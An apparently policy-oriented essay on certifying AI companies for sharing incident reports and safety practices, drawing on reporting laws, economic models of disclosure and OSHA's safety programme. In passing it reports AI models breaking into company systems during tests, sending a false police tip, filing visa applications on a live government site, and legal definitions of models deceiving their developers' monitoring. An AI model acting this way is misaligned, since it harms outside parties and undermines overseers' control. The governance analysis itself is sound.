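# Certification as a reward for sharing AI incidents and best practices

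## Background: sharing, certification and the proposal to join them

Certification as a reward for sharing is a proposal in AI governance. An organisation that tells others about its AI failures, or about how it keeps its systems safe, would earn a certificate, a better rating or an associated benefit. A case from 2026 illustrates the kind of lesson that could be shared. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public only after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models also entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), so every developer running such tests had reason to want to know how a test could reach real machines.

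In AI, the proposal has mostly not been put into practice. It combines work on how organisations share safety information with separate work on how certificates function, and each body of work has its own vocabulary.

### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit that its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, someone leaves a test environment open to the internet, and an engineer closes it before any model gets out. A best practice is a method for making or running AI safely that an organisation recommends to others. Despite the name, the organisation may not have shown that the method works.

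The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, terms that people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information sharing is a continuing and usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, and its purpose is to learn before something goes wrong. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets a defined threshold. The organisation then sends information one way, to an authority or other central body, generally because a law or an agreement requires it, and the purpose is oversight.

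The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that most anomalies and warning signs fall below any sensible reporting threshold, and that a mandatory rule broad enough to cover them would make serious reports harder to pick out and might discourage firms from volunteering the rest. It also warns that firms will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow mandatory rules, since a broad duty would fall on them. Its distinction is still useful, because a certificate for compulsory reporting would show little more than compliance with the law, while one for voluntary sharing could show something extra. But when sharing is voluntary, the certifier has no legal list of events against which to check what an organisation has shared.

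Certification is a statement by a certifier that an organisation or product meets set criteria. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) name three other parties: the applicant, who seeks the certificate; the assessor, who examines whether the applicant meets the criteria; and the audience, who relies on the result. For example, a company might build an AI system, a consulting firm assess it, a government agency certify it, and consumers use the certificate when they choose what to buy. One body can fill several of these roles. An applicant that is also its own certifier is self-certifying, which implies a conflict of interest.

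Three neighbouring terms need keeping apart from certification:

- An audit is an examination of an organisation's records, systems or conduct against stated criteria. It may lead to a certificate, but it may equally end in a published report or a private letter.
- A rating is a published grade or score, which the rater gives whether or not the organisation asked for it. A company can avoid a bad certification result by never applying; it cannot avoid a rating in that way.
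- Accreditation is the approval of a certifier by a higher body. In health care the word also means the approval of a hospital.

Malta's government launched a certification programme for AI systems in 2020. A public authority reviews each application, an auditor confirms the result, and the same authority accredits the auditors.

A certifier can assess a product or an organisation. A product certificate describes a particular AI system, perhaps in a particular use, and an update to the system can make it out of date. An organisational certificate describes how a company behaves, including what it records, who reviews those records and what it shares. Companies, rather than their models, disclose failures, so a certificate for sharing has to be organisational. Cihon and colleagues rated third-party certification of both kinds as moderately feasible. They thought organisational certificates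 would match actual conduct well, because auditors already know how to examine a company's management. Their rating for product certificates on the same measure is high in the summary table but medium in the text. All these ratings are their own judgements, based on research on certification in other industries and a handful of AI programmes.

### How the proposal took shape

Four pieces of work supply the main ideas. The earliest is a 59-author report from 2020 on trustworthy AI development, whose contributors wanted developers to publish case studies of undesired or unexpected behaviour, including behaviour that could have caused harm but did not. They recognised that developers seldom do this because the organisation that shares bears the embarrassment alone, while others benefit. They mainly proposed infrastructure for sharing. A neutral third party would collect reports under non-disclosure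 agreements and remove the names, a database would store the reports, and researchers would search them for patterns. The contributors conceded that a record of sharing could not by itself prove that an organisation had shared everything. They left for later the question of whether governments should eventually require or reward reporting.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) summarised and updated that report and gave the difficulty its standard name, a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each does better by holding back. A developer that discloses its own incidents damages its reputation, and disclosure is even less attractive if it cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs. Avin and colleagues thought regulators might one day make sharing compulsory. They suggested encouraging it until then, for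 example by letting developers disclose anonymously to a trusted third party.

Anonymity reduces the downsides of sharing but does not increase the benefits. It also complicates certification, since outsiders cannot credit an organisation for a report when they do not know who wrote it. An intermediary would have to know which organisation wrote the report and vouch for that organisation publicly without revealing the report. Avin and colleagues discussed a similar role for outside auditors, who would see restricted information and then testify to the truth of a company's claims. However, they treated auditing as a separate mechanism and did not propose that auditors check whether a company's incident reports are complete.

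Certification entered the discussion separately, through work by Cihon and colleagues on unequal information. A developer knows far more about its systems and conduct than its customers or regulators do. Cihon and colleagues use the term credence attributes for qualities that outsiders can discover only through repeated observation or at great expense, such as bias in an AI system. They use the term Potemkin attributes, after the sham villages of Russian legend, for qualities that outsiders cannot discover however long they watch, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release. Whether a company shares all of its incidents or only the flattering ones seems to be another Potemkin attribute, because an outsider who sees three reports cannot tell whether there were three incidents or thirty. A certifier with access to the company's internal records could tell. Companies that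 shared honestly would then get credit that silent competitors could not claim, and the prospect of that credit might change how companies behave.

That argument depends on the certificate being accurate, and Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certificates fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certified company does not do what the criteria require. For example, it could hold a certificate for openness while withholding its worst incident. In means-ends decoupling, the company faithfully meets the criteria, but the scheme does not achieve its purpose. For example, the company could file hundreds of punctual reports from which nobody learns anything.

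They recommend addressing the first failure through repeated assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork. They say that failing an assessment must hurt the applicant's reputation or sales, but that the assessment must not be so burdensome that it deters good candidates. For the second failure, they recommend criteria that fit the applicant's circumstances and promote a change in its internal culture, since rigid rules encourage box-ticking.

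The evidence that certification can work comes from outside AI. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms were more likely to have the required practices in place and that firms with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, which may arise because well-run firms are more likely to apply. Cihon and colleagues had almost no evidence on AI certification. Of the seven programmes and proposals they reviewed, Malta's had not yet received any applications, and none, as they describe them, focused on sharing incidents.

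The two lines of thought meet in Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*. One of the two works in India's Department of Telecommunications and the other at a defence technology institute in Pune. Their framework runs from the general to the particular:

1. laws, regulations and policies;
2. standards, which turn the law's principles into specific requirements;
3. procedures for assessing whether a system or organisation meets the standards;
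4. tools and metrics for carrying out those procedures;
5. certification of the result.

Agarwal and Nene tried their framework on two subjects, fairness in AI and AI incident reporting, and found the second undeveloped at every layer. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections of AI failures, used different definitions and relied on people entering cases by hand. There was no agreed method for grading an incident's severity or establishing its cause, and nobody certified organisations for how they reported incidents. Agarwal and Nene proposed that independent auditors or regulators certify organisations based on their reporting procedures, verification methods and use of a common classification. Organisations that met the standard could "gain recognition or incentives".

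This is the most explicit version of the proposal, and it takes up one paragraph. Agarwal and Nene do not say what the incentives would be, who would fund them, or how large they would have to be to outweigh the damage of a disclosure. Their criteria concern how an organisation reports, so one with orderly procedures but little candour might pass. The proposal does not cover best practices. Certification is the fifth layer of their framework and needs definitions, severity grades and tools from the layers below, which by their account did not exist. They note that certification would burden small firms most, and they suggest subsidies and training to help.

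Part of their diagnosis is out of date. They found the top layer patchy in 2025, but it has since gained several laws specifically on reporting AI incidents.

### What the law already requires

A voluntary certificate can only reward conduct that goes beyond what the law requires, so its scope depends on what developers must already report. Three US states and the European Union have set the relevant reporting rules.

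The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three state laws and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is classed as large, and has further duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

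New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps California's computing power and revenue thresholds but shortens the reporting deadline. Illinois followed on 7 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which borrows many of its main obligations from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois law the same start date as New York's, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the duty to publish a safety framework a year later.

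| Law | Who must report | Ordinary deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 72 hours from a finding, or a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
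| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, presumptively those above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a missed report, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states these fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no such fine for failing to. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires independent third-party audits of frontier developers, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days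 of receiving it.

The deadlines are short, but the definition of an incident lets most events through. California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
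- loss of control of a model, where death or bodily injury results;
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed. Fischer and Presta compared the state laws in November 2026 and found that none of the year's break-ins by AI agents had clearly met the definition.

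The required report also contains little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time, and New York asks for the same. Neither state asks for the cause or the remedy, which another developer would most want to know. Other developers don't receive the reports either. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the states will release only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the Californian law, lists how incident information is sorted as one of the design choices that will shape for years how the state manages AI risk.

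In Europe the duty is less strict about timing and may cover more kinds of incident. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without "undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. What counts as serious is in dispute. The Act's definition refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta doubt that it covers a cybersecurity breach that causes none of these. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

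American federal law has no equivalent. Merken and Scarcella, writing for Reuters in September 2026, found no general duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older rules cover some incidents. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. If it passed, companies would have to report many events that they can now choose to withhold, which would leave fewer voluntary disclosures for a certificate to reward.

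Much incident reporting is still voluntary, including reports of nearly all near misses, most incidents that injure nobody, and incidents involving models below the computing threshold. California encourages reports about those smaller models but does not require them. Disclosing causes and remedies is also voluntary, even when the incident itself must be reported. Sharing best practices is partly mandatory. Large frontier developers must already publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and incorporate the industry's agreed practices, so they could hardly expect a reward for publishing one. However, they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, which may well include the working detail another company would need to copy a method. The three state laws also bind only developers of frontier models, so a hospital or bank that runs somebody else's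 model has no duty under them to report what went wrong.

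## Why organisations keep incidents and methods to themselves

Much of what the law lets companies withhold would be useful to others. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which measures would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. But the drawbacks of sharing go well beyond embarrassment.

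### What sharing costs

The most obvious risk is a lawsuit. In American courts, a person who sues a company can demand its relevant documents before trial, a procedure called discovery. A candid incident report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that these details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. Discovery also covers internal documents, so the risk begins when somebody writes the report, even if the company never shares it. A best practice carries much less legal risk because it describes what a company does rather than whom it hurt. But a company that recommends a test and then skips it may have given a plaintiff evidence that it knew it should have run the test.

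Reporting an incident can also draw criticism from the authorities. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. An organisation that discloses an incident may therefore have to answer for its timing as well as the event, even to an agency that does not regulate AI. Publishing a method rarely invites this kind of scrutiny.

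Evidence from computer security gives some support to Avin and colleagues' emphasis on reputational damage. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, cite a 2002 industry report in which IT executives worried more about the effect of breaches on consumer confidence than about direct financial losses. Sharing best practices, by contrast, usually helps a company's reputation, because publishing a good method makes it look competent.

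Competition discourages organisations from sharing incidents and methods. Reporting an incident may send customers to a competitor, and sharing a method gives competitors something they would otherwise have had to develop or buy. Avin and colleagues add that cooperation between companies and common industry standards can both raise concerns under antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors.

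A report may also reveal weaknesses to attackers, especially if it leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre in the United States that collects reports of security flaws. In one, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. In the other, a security company stopped working with CERT in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed its findings to third parties. The risk is greater with AI. A software company can often fix a flaw before describing it, but Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that fixing a flaw in an AI model may require expensive retraining or may not be possible at all. Developers may therefore keep running systems with known weaknesses, which a frank report would reveal. Sharing best practices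 is less risky, but a detailed account of how a company monitors its models may still help an attacker work out what the monitoring misses.

Finally, sharing takes staff time. In October 2026 three American federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. A careful company would do much of this anyway, but it would still have to edit the report for outsiders and have lawyers review it. Writing up a method also takes time, particularly if others need to use it on different systems.

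Overall, the law, the authorities and reputation weigh mainly on incidents. For best practices, the main deterrent is that rivals benefit.

### McGregor's explanation, and how far it goes

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that companies and governments would also collect and share their own incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he concedes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he attributes the companies' silence mainly to liability. He reasons that a catalogue of incidents documents harms, which a plaintiff must establish to win damages. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to document them. Courts are also becoming readier to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction,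 with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome.

McGregor thinks companies do pay attention to their failures. Many collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This is sensible advice for a single company, but it does not by itself help other companies learn from those incidents.

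McGregor's account rests on eight years of experience and many conversations. He does not cite a case in which a plaintiff used a company's shared AI incident report against it, and the social media verdict is evidence of growing liability, not of a penalty for sharing. One way to test his explanation is to look at information further removed from injury, such as security incidents. McGregor suggests that governments start with these, because the politics are easier and the institutions already exist. Yet Musser and colleagues, reporting on a 2022 workshop of AI and security specialists, found that organisations rarely shared what they knew about AI vulnerabilities and attacks. Participants blamed the lack of a trusted forum, along with bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers. Ordinary computer security had a similar problem two decades earlier. In a 2002 survey cited in *Sharing Information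 on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), about 48% of respondents said that their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said that it notified an industry centre set up for the purpose.

The comparison is imperfect, since security breaches lead to lawsuits too. But it suggests that liability is only part of the explanation, and it hardly explains why companies keep their methods private. McGregor is probably right that liability matters most where someone has been hurt. Anthropic told the American government in 2026 that one of its models, during testing, had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them, and there was no obvious plaintiff. A company would find it much harder to volunteer a report about a user's death. Legal protection for reports, which a later section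 discusses, would reduce this deterrent but leave most of the others in place.

### Free riding among five firms

Even if sharing had few drawbacks, the collective action problem would remain, because each company could free ride by reading the others' reports without contributing any.

Suppose that five firms each have one incident from which the others could learn. A firm that releases a report loses 5, counting legal risk, embarrassment and staff time, while the other four gain 2 each, or 8 in total. If all five share, each gains 8 from the others' reports and loses 5 by releasing its own, so each ends up 3 better off than if nobody shared.

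A firm that withholds its report while the other four share theirs does better than any of them, because it receives 8 and gives up nothing. The table shows a firm's net gain under three sets of rules.

| Other firms that share | Withhold | Share | Share, and receive a payment of 6 | Share, if only contributors may read (withholding then earns 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
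| 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

If firms aren't paid to share and anyone can read what they share, a firm is 5 worse off sharing than withholding in every row. All five firms therefore withhold, and together they miss out on a gain of 15.

With a payment of 6 for sharing, a firm does better by 1 in every row if it shares, so it has reason to share even if the others don't. The readers could fund the payment, because each report is worth 8 to them, and any payment between 5 and 8 leaves both they and the sharing firm better off. A certificate would have to provide a benefit of similar size by other means.

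Real reports differ in cost, unlike those in the example. A report on a minor bug might cost its author 1 and a report on a fatal failure 100. A flat reward of 6 would then attract the minor report but leave the fatal failure unreported.

If only contributors can see the reports, a firm that withholds gets nothing. It therefore gains by sharing if at least three of the other firms share, and loses by sharing if fewer do. Either all five end up sharing or none do, and the difficulty is getting the first firms to share. A sponsor could promise to cover early contributors' losses, and would owe nothing once all five had joined.

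A contributors-only pool needs no permanent reward, but it has weaknesses. A firm could gain access to four good reports by submitting a trivial one. Members might share reports with outside firms, which would weaken the reason to join. If members kept the reports confidential, a hospital or bank with nothing to contribute could not learn from them.

### Two models of shared security information

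Economists studied these incentives in computer security after the United States government began encouraging companies to form sharing centres in 1998. Gordon and colleagues model two firms, each protecting a set of data. A firm loses a fixed amount, L, if its data is breached. The chance of a breach, P, falls as the firm spends more on security, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. P also falls when the other firm shares what it knows, by an amount that depends on that firm's spending and the portion of its knowledge it shares. Each firm chooses its spending, x, to minimise its total expected cost, P × L + x.

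By design, this model leaves out several of the costs described above. Sharing does not embarrass a firm, and neither firm profits when the other is breached.

Suppose first that an outside body sets how much each firm shares and enforces it at no cost. Each firm then spends the same as before or less, because it can use the other firm's knowledge. In the simplest version, each dollar's worth of knowledge a firm receives replaces a dollar of its own spending. In one of the paper's examples, two firms would spend 10 and 8 on their own. If the first shares a quarter of its knowledge and the second shares half, their spending falls to roughly 7 and 6. The first firm's 7, plus half of the other's 6, gives it the protection it used to buy for 10. Both firms save money and are as secure as before.

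When knowledge and spending are not such exact substitutes, sharing can raise or lower security. Shared knowledge lets a firm spend less and stay equally secure. If one more dollar at that lower level of spending would add more protection than the last dollar did before sharing, the firm puts some of its savings back into security and becomes safer. If it would add less, the firm cuts further and becomes less safe. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk costs it.

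Gordon and colleagues then let each firm decide how much to share, and in the only equilibrium neither shares anything, even though sharing has no direct cost. When one firm shares more, the other spends less on its own security and learns less that could protect the first. Each firm therefore withholds information to keep the other spending. So removing the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment would not be enough to make these firms share.

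Their remedy is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the others would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm then cares about its partners' breaches as if they were its own, and if everyone behaves well, the charges and subsidies balance on average. To set the amounts, however, the organisers would need to measure every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk, and nobody has information that good about AI. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies tied to how much a firm shares, but they say these would need formal auditing and warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

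Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms sell competing products. Each chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. The shared information may leak and frighten customers away. But customers also know that the firms are cooperating, and each firm's sharing makes them more confident in the other's product.

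A firm can benefit from sharing information that makes its rival more attractive, because a rival facing stronger demand raises its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. Up to a point, this gain outweighs the harm from leaks. Sharing and investment then reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both. Firms share more when they are larger and when their products are closer substitutes, provided that one firm's investment does not draw too many customers away from the other. Even so, they share less than would be best for the industry as a whole, and the best level for society is higher still.

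The hopeful result depends on how customers respond. If sharing lowers demand for the other firm's product instead of raising it, neither firm shares anything. Sharing is also less attractive when security costs grow with sales and shared knowledge reduces those costs, because the rival can then afford to cut its price. This may well be the case in AI, where monitoring a model costs more as more people use it.

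In the first model, sharing lets firms spend less on security, but in the second it can lead them to spend more, because security attracts customers and sharing makes investment in security more profitable. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that spending would also rise in their model if shared information made a firm's own spending more productive, but they call this unrealistic. It seems more realistic for AI incidents. A developer that learns how a rival's model escaped from a test onto the internet has a new reason to pay for checks on its own tests. A borrowed method, however, is more likely to replace work the developer would otherwise have done.

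Neither model has been fitted to AI companies. For certification, the most useful point is probably Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that customers know which firms share. Customers of AI companies mostly do not know which companies share, but they could learn it from a certificate.

### Why silence does not give a company away

A well-known argument in economics implies that companies should disclose without any reward. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie on a label. If unlabelled boxes sold at the price of an average box, a seller with 100 apples would label the box to get a higher price. Buyers would then expect fewer apples in unlabelled boxes, so a seller with 99 would label too, and so on down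 until buyers assumed that any unlabelled box was empty. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but cannot misstate them. Buyers treat anything he withholds as very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to reveal everything.

If this held for AI, customers would assume the worst of any company that did not publish its incident record, so nearly every company would publish. But the argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing, buyers can check what is disclosed, and they know that the seller has something to disclose.

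The costs described earlier break the first condition. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), works through a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure is truthful but expensive. In the apple example, suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100 and that a label costs as much as 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave their boxes unlabelled. The average unlabelled box holds 10 apples, which is what a seller with 20 would have left after paying for the label. Buyers can still infer that an unlabelled box holds fewer than 20 apples, but no longer that it is empty.

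The third condition is the more serious problem for incident reporting. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold even information whose release would not change their firm's future earnings, so lawsuits and rivals play no part. One of its explanations, which Jiang sets out step by step, is that outsiders cannot tell whether the manager knows anything. In the apple example, some sellers have not counted their apples and have to stay silent. Buyers therefore give an unlabelled box some benefit of the doubt, and sellers who have counted and found few apples can stay silent and pass as sellers who have not counted.

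Let p be the chance that a seller has not counted, and y the number of apples below which a seller who has counted stays silent. At the cut-off, a seller does equally well with or without a label, so y must equal the average content of the unlabelled boxes. When every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, this gives

p(50 − y) = (1 − p)y²/200.

The more confident buyers are that a seller has counted their apples, the less the seller can hide. If half of the sellers have not counted, those who have counted fewer than about 41 apples stay silent. The cut-off falls to about 24 if one seller in ten has not counted, and to about 9 if one in a hundred has not.

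It is hard to tell why a company has reported no AI incidents. It may have had none, or it may have failed to notice them, as Anthropic failed for about two months to notice the false police tip. Musser and colleagues observed that detecting some attacks on AI takes machine-learning expertise that many security teams lack. Silence also makes a company look better here than in Dye's model, where sellers who know nothing are of average quality. The silent AI companies include those that have had no incidents, which cannot easily prove their clean record. A company that reports an incident shows that it is not one of them.

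Jiang also infers that firms disclose more bad news when outsiders are more confident that they have information, and that bad news from other sources makes firms more likely to disclose their own. Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper had asked, which is consistent with the second implication. A certifier could act on the first by establishing that a company has working systems for detecting incidents, so that customers could no longer attribute its silence to ignorance. Without such a check, a company can protect its record by making little effort to detect incidents.

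## Scoring incident reporting without rewarding silence

Once a certifier knows that a company can detect its incidents, it has to decide how to score the company's reporting. The simplest score is the number of incidents reported, but this works badly whether the certifier rewards low numbers or high ones.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Three quantities determine how many reports a company files:

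reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported.

Suppose firm A has 50 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and reports 90% of those, so it files 36 reports. Firm B has 100 incidents, detects 30% and reports half of those, so it files 15. B looks more than twice as safe as A if we count reports, though it had twice as many incidents. Outsiders hear about 72% of A's incidents and 15% of B's.

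Changes from one year to the next are just as hard to interpret, as the table shows.

| Firm | Incidents | Detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| A, after halving its incidents | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| A, after halving the share it reports | 50 | 40 | 18 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| B, after matching A's detection | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| B, after matching A's detection and candour | 100 | 80 | 72 |

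A's reported total falls from 36 to 18 if it has half as many incidents, but also if it reports half as large a share of them. B's total rises from 15 to 72 if it finds and reports incidents as well as A does, even though it is no more dangerous than before. A certifier that rewarded low totals would therefore penalize B for improving its reporting.

The certifier would at least have to adjust for size, since a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day will have more incidents than one whose agents carry out a thousand. But a rate per million tasks, like the raw total, leaves out every incident the company missed or kept to itself.

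Rewarding high report counts causes different problems. B could overtake A by splitting its 15 incidents into 45 reports or by adding 30 reports of trivial bugs. Other developers would learn nothing more and would have to read through the padding to find the serious cases. Even without padding, the more dangerous of two equally candid firms would get the better score because it has more incidents to report.

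### A safety award that required low injury rates

Workplace safety provides an example of rewarding low injury numbers. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator, set up the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) to recognise worksites with exemplary safety systems. OSHA exempted members from routine inspections but still inspected them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

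A site needed a safety system with four elements: committed managers and involved employees, analysis of hazards, measures to control them, and training. It also needed injury and illness rates below its industry's average, measured as recordable cases per 100 full-time employees. Before admitting a site, OSHA usually sent three to five staff for about four days to interview people, walk through the premises and check the reported rates.

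The main evidence on how this worked is *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO examined the files of a random sample of 184 sites in the programme's most demanding tier. It also looked at every member site where it could establish that a worker had died between January 2003 and August 2008, and interviewed officials and workers.

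Some workers told GAO that managers used the rate requirement to pressure them not to report injuries. GAO did not measure how common this was, but it compared the rates that sites had reported with those OSHA found when it visited. The two differed at roughly 37 of the 105 sampled sites for which GAO had data (35%). It had no data for the other 43% of the sample. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. GAO did not report how many sites overstated their rates and how many understated them, so the discrepancies are better evidence of unreliable figures than of deliberate concealment.

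OSHA's own checks were weak. Its regional offices needed written approval to see medical information about injuries when verifying a site's rates, but in almost 80% of cases they had not obtained that approval before visiting.

The rule did not reliably keep dangerous sites out either. In 2007, 12% of member sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's. One reported a rate of 10.0 when its industry averaged 2.4. Of the 30 sites where workers had died, 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, and one of those had three fatal accidents. Another kept its top-tier status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, including seven serious ones and one for discrepancies in its injury logs. So workers may have felt pressure to stay silent under a rule that OSHA did not consistently enforce.

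OSHA officials defended the programme by noting that members' reported rates were about 50% below their industries' averages, which they called the best measure of its performance. This argument is partly circular, because a site needed a below-average rate to join. Low rates could also reflect underreporting, or the kind of company that applies. OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the programme, which might have helped distinguish between these explanations. A survey it commissioned from Gallup in 2005 did not resolve the question, because only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody validated their answers.

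Some workers supported the programme too, telling GAO that it had improved cooperation with managers, and at one site it had resolved several hazards that workers had been trying to get fixed for years. GAO's review shows only that OSHA could not tell from the rates whether the VPP had made workplaces safer, not that it had failed to do so. OSHA agreed to improve its record-keeping and its supervision of the regions. *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009), by OSHA's then acting head, ordered regional offices to make changes.

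A rule that rewards low incident counts would probably do more damage in AI than in workplace safety. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, and a doctor may have recorded it. When an AI agent exceeds its permissions, there may be no victim and no record outside the company. Companies can also create the same pressure not to report by paying managers a bonus for a year with few incidents. A certifier should therefore avoid rewarding low counts in its own criteria and also ask how a company pays the people who decide what to report.

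OSHA had better information than the rates, because each member wrote an annual assessment of its own safety system, listing the hazards it had found and what it had done about them. But these assessments mostly stayed in the regional offices, and the national office did not use them to judge the programme. An AI certifier could base its score on assessments like these.

### Two sources of criteria

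*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary federal guidance published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is the most detailed official starting point. It uses "super intelligence" for what most people call advanced AI. It sets out ten practices in five stages: preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The reporting stage covers coordinating with those affected, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

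The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

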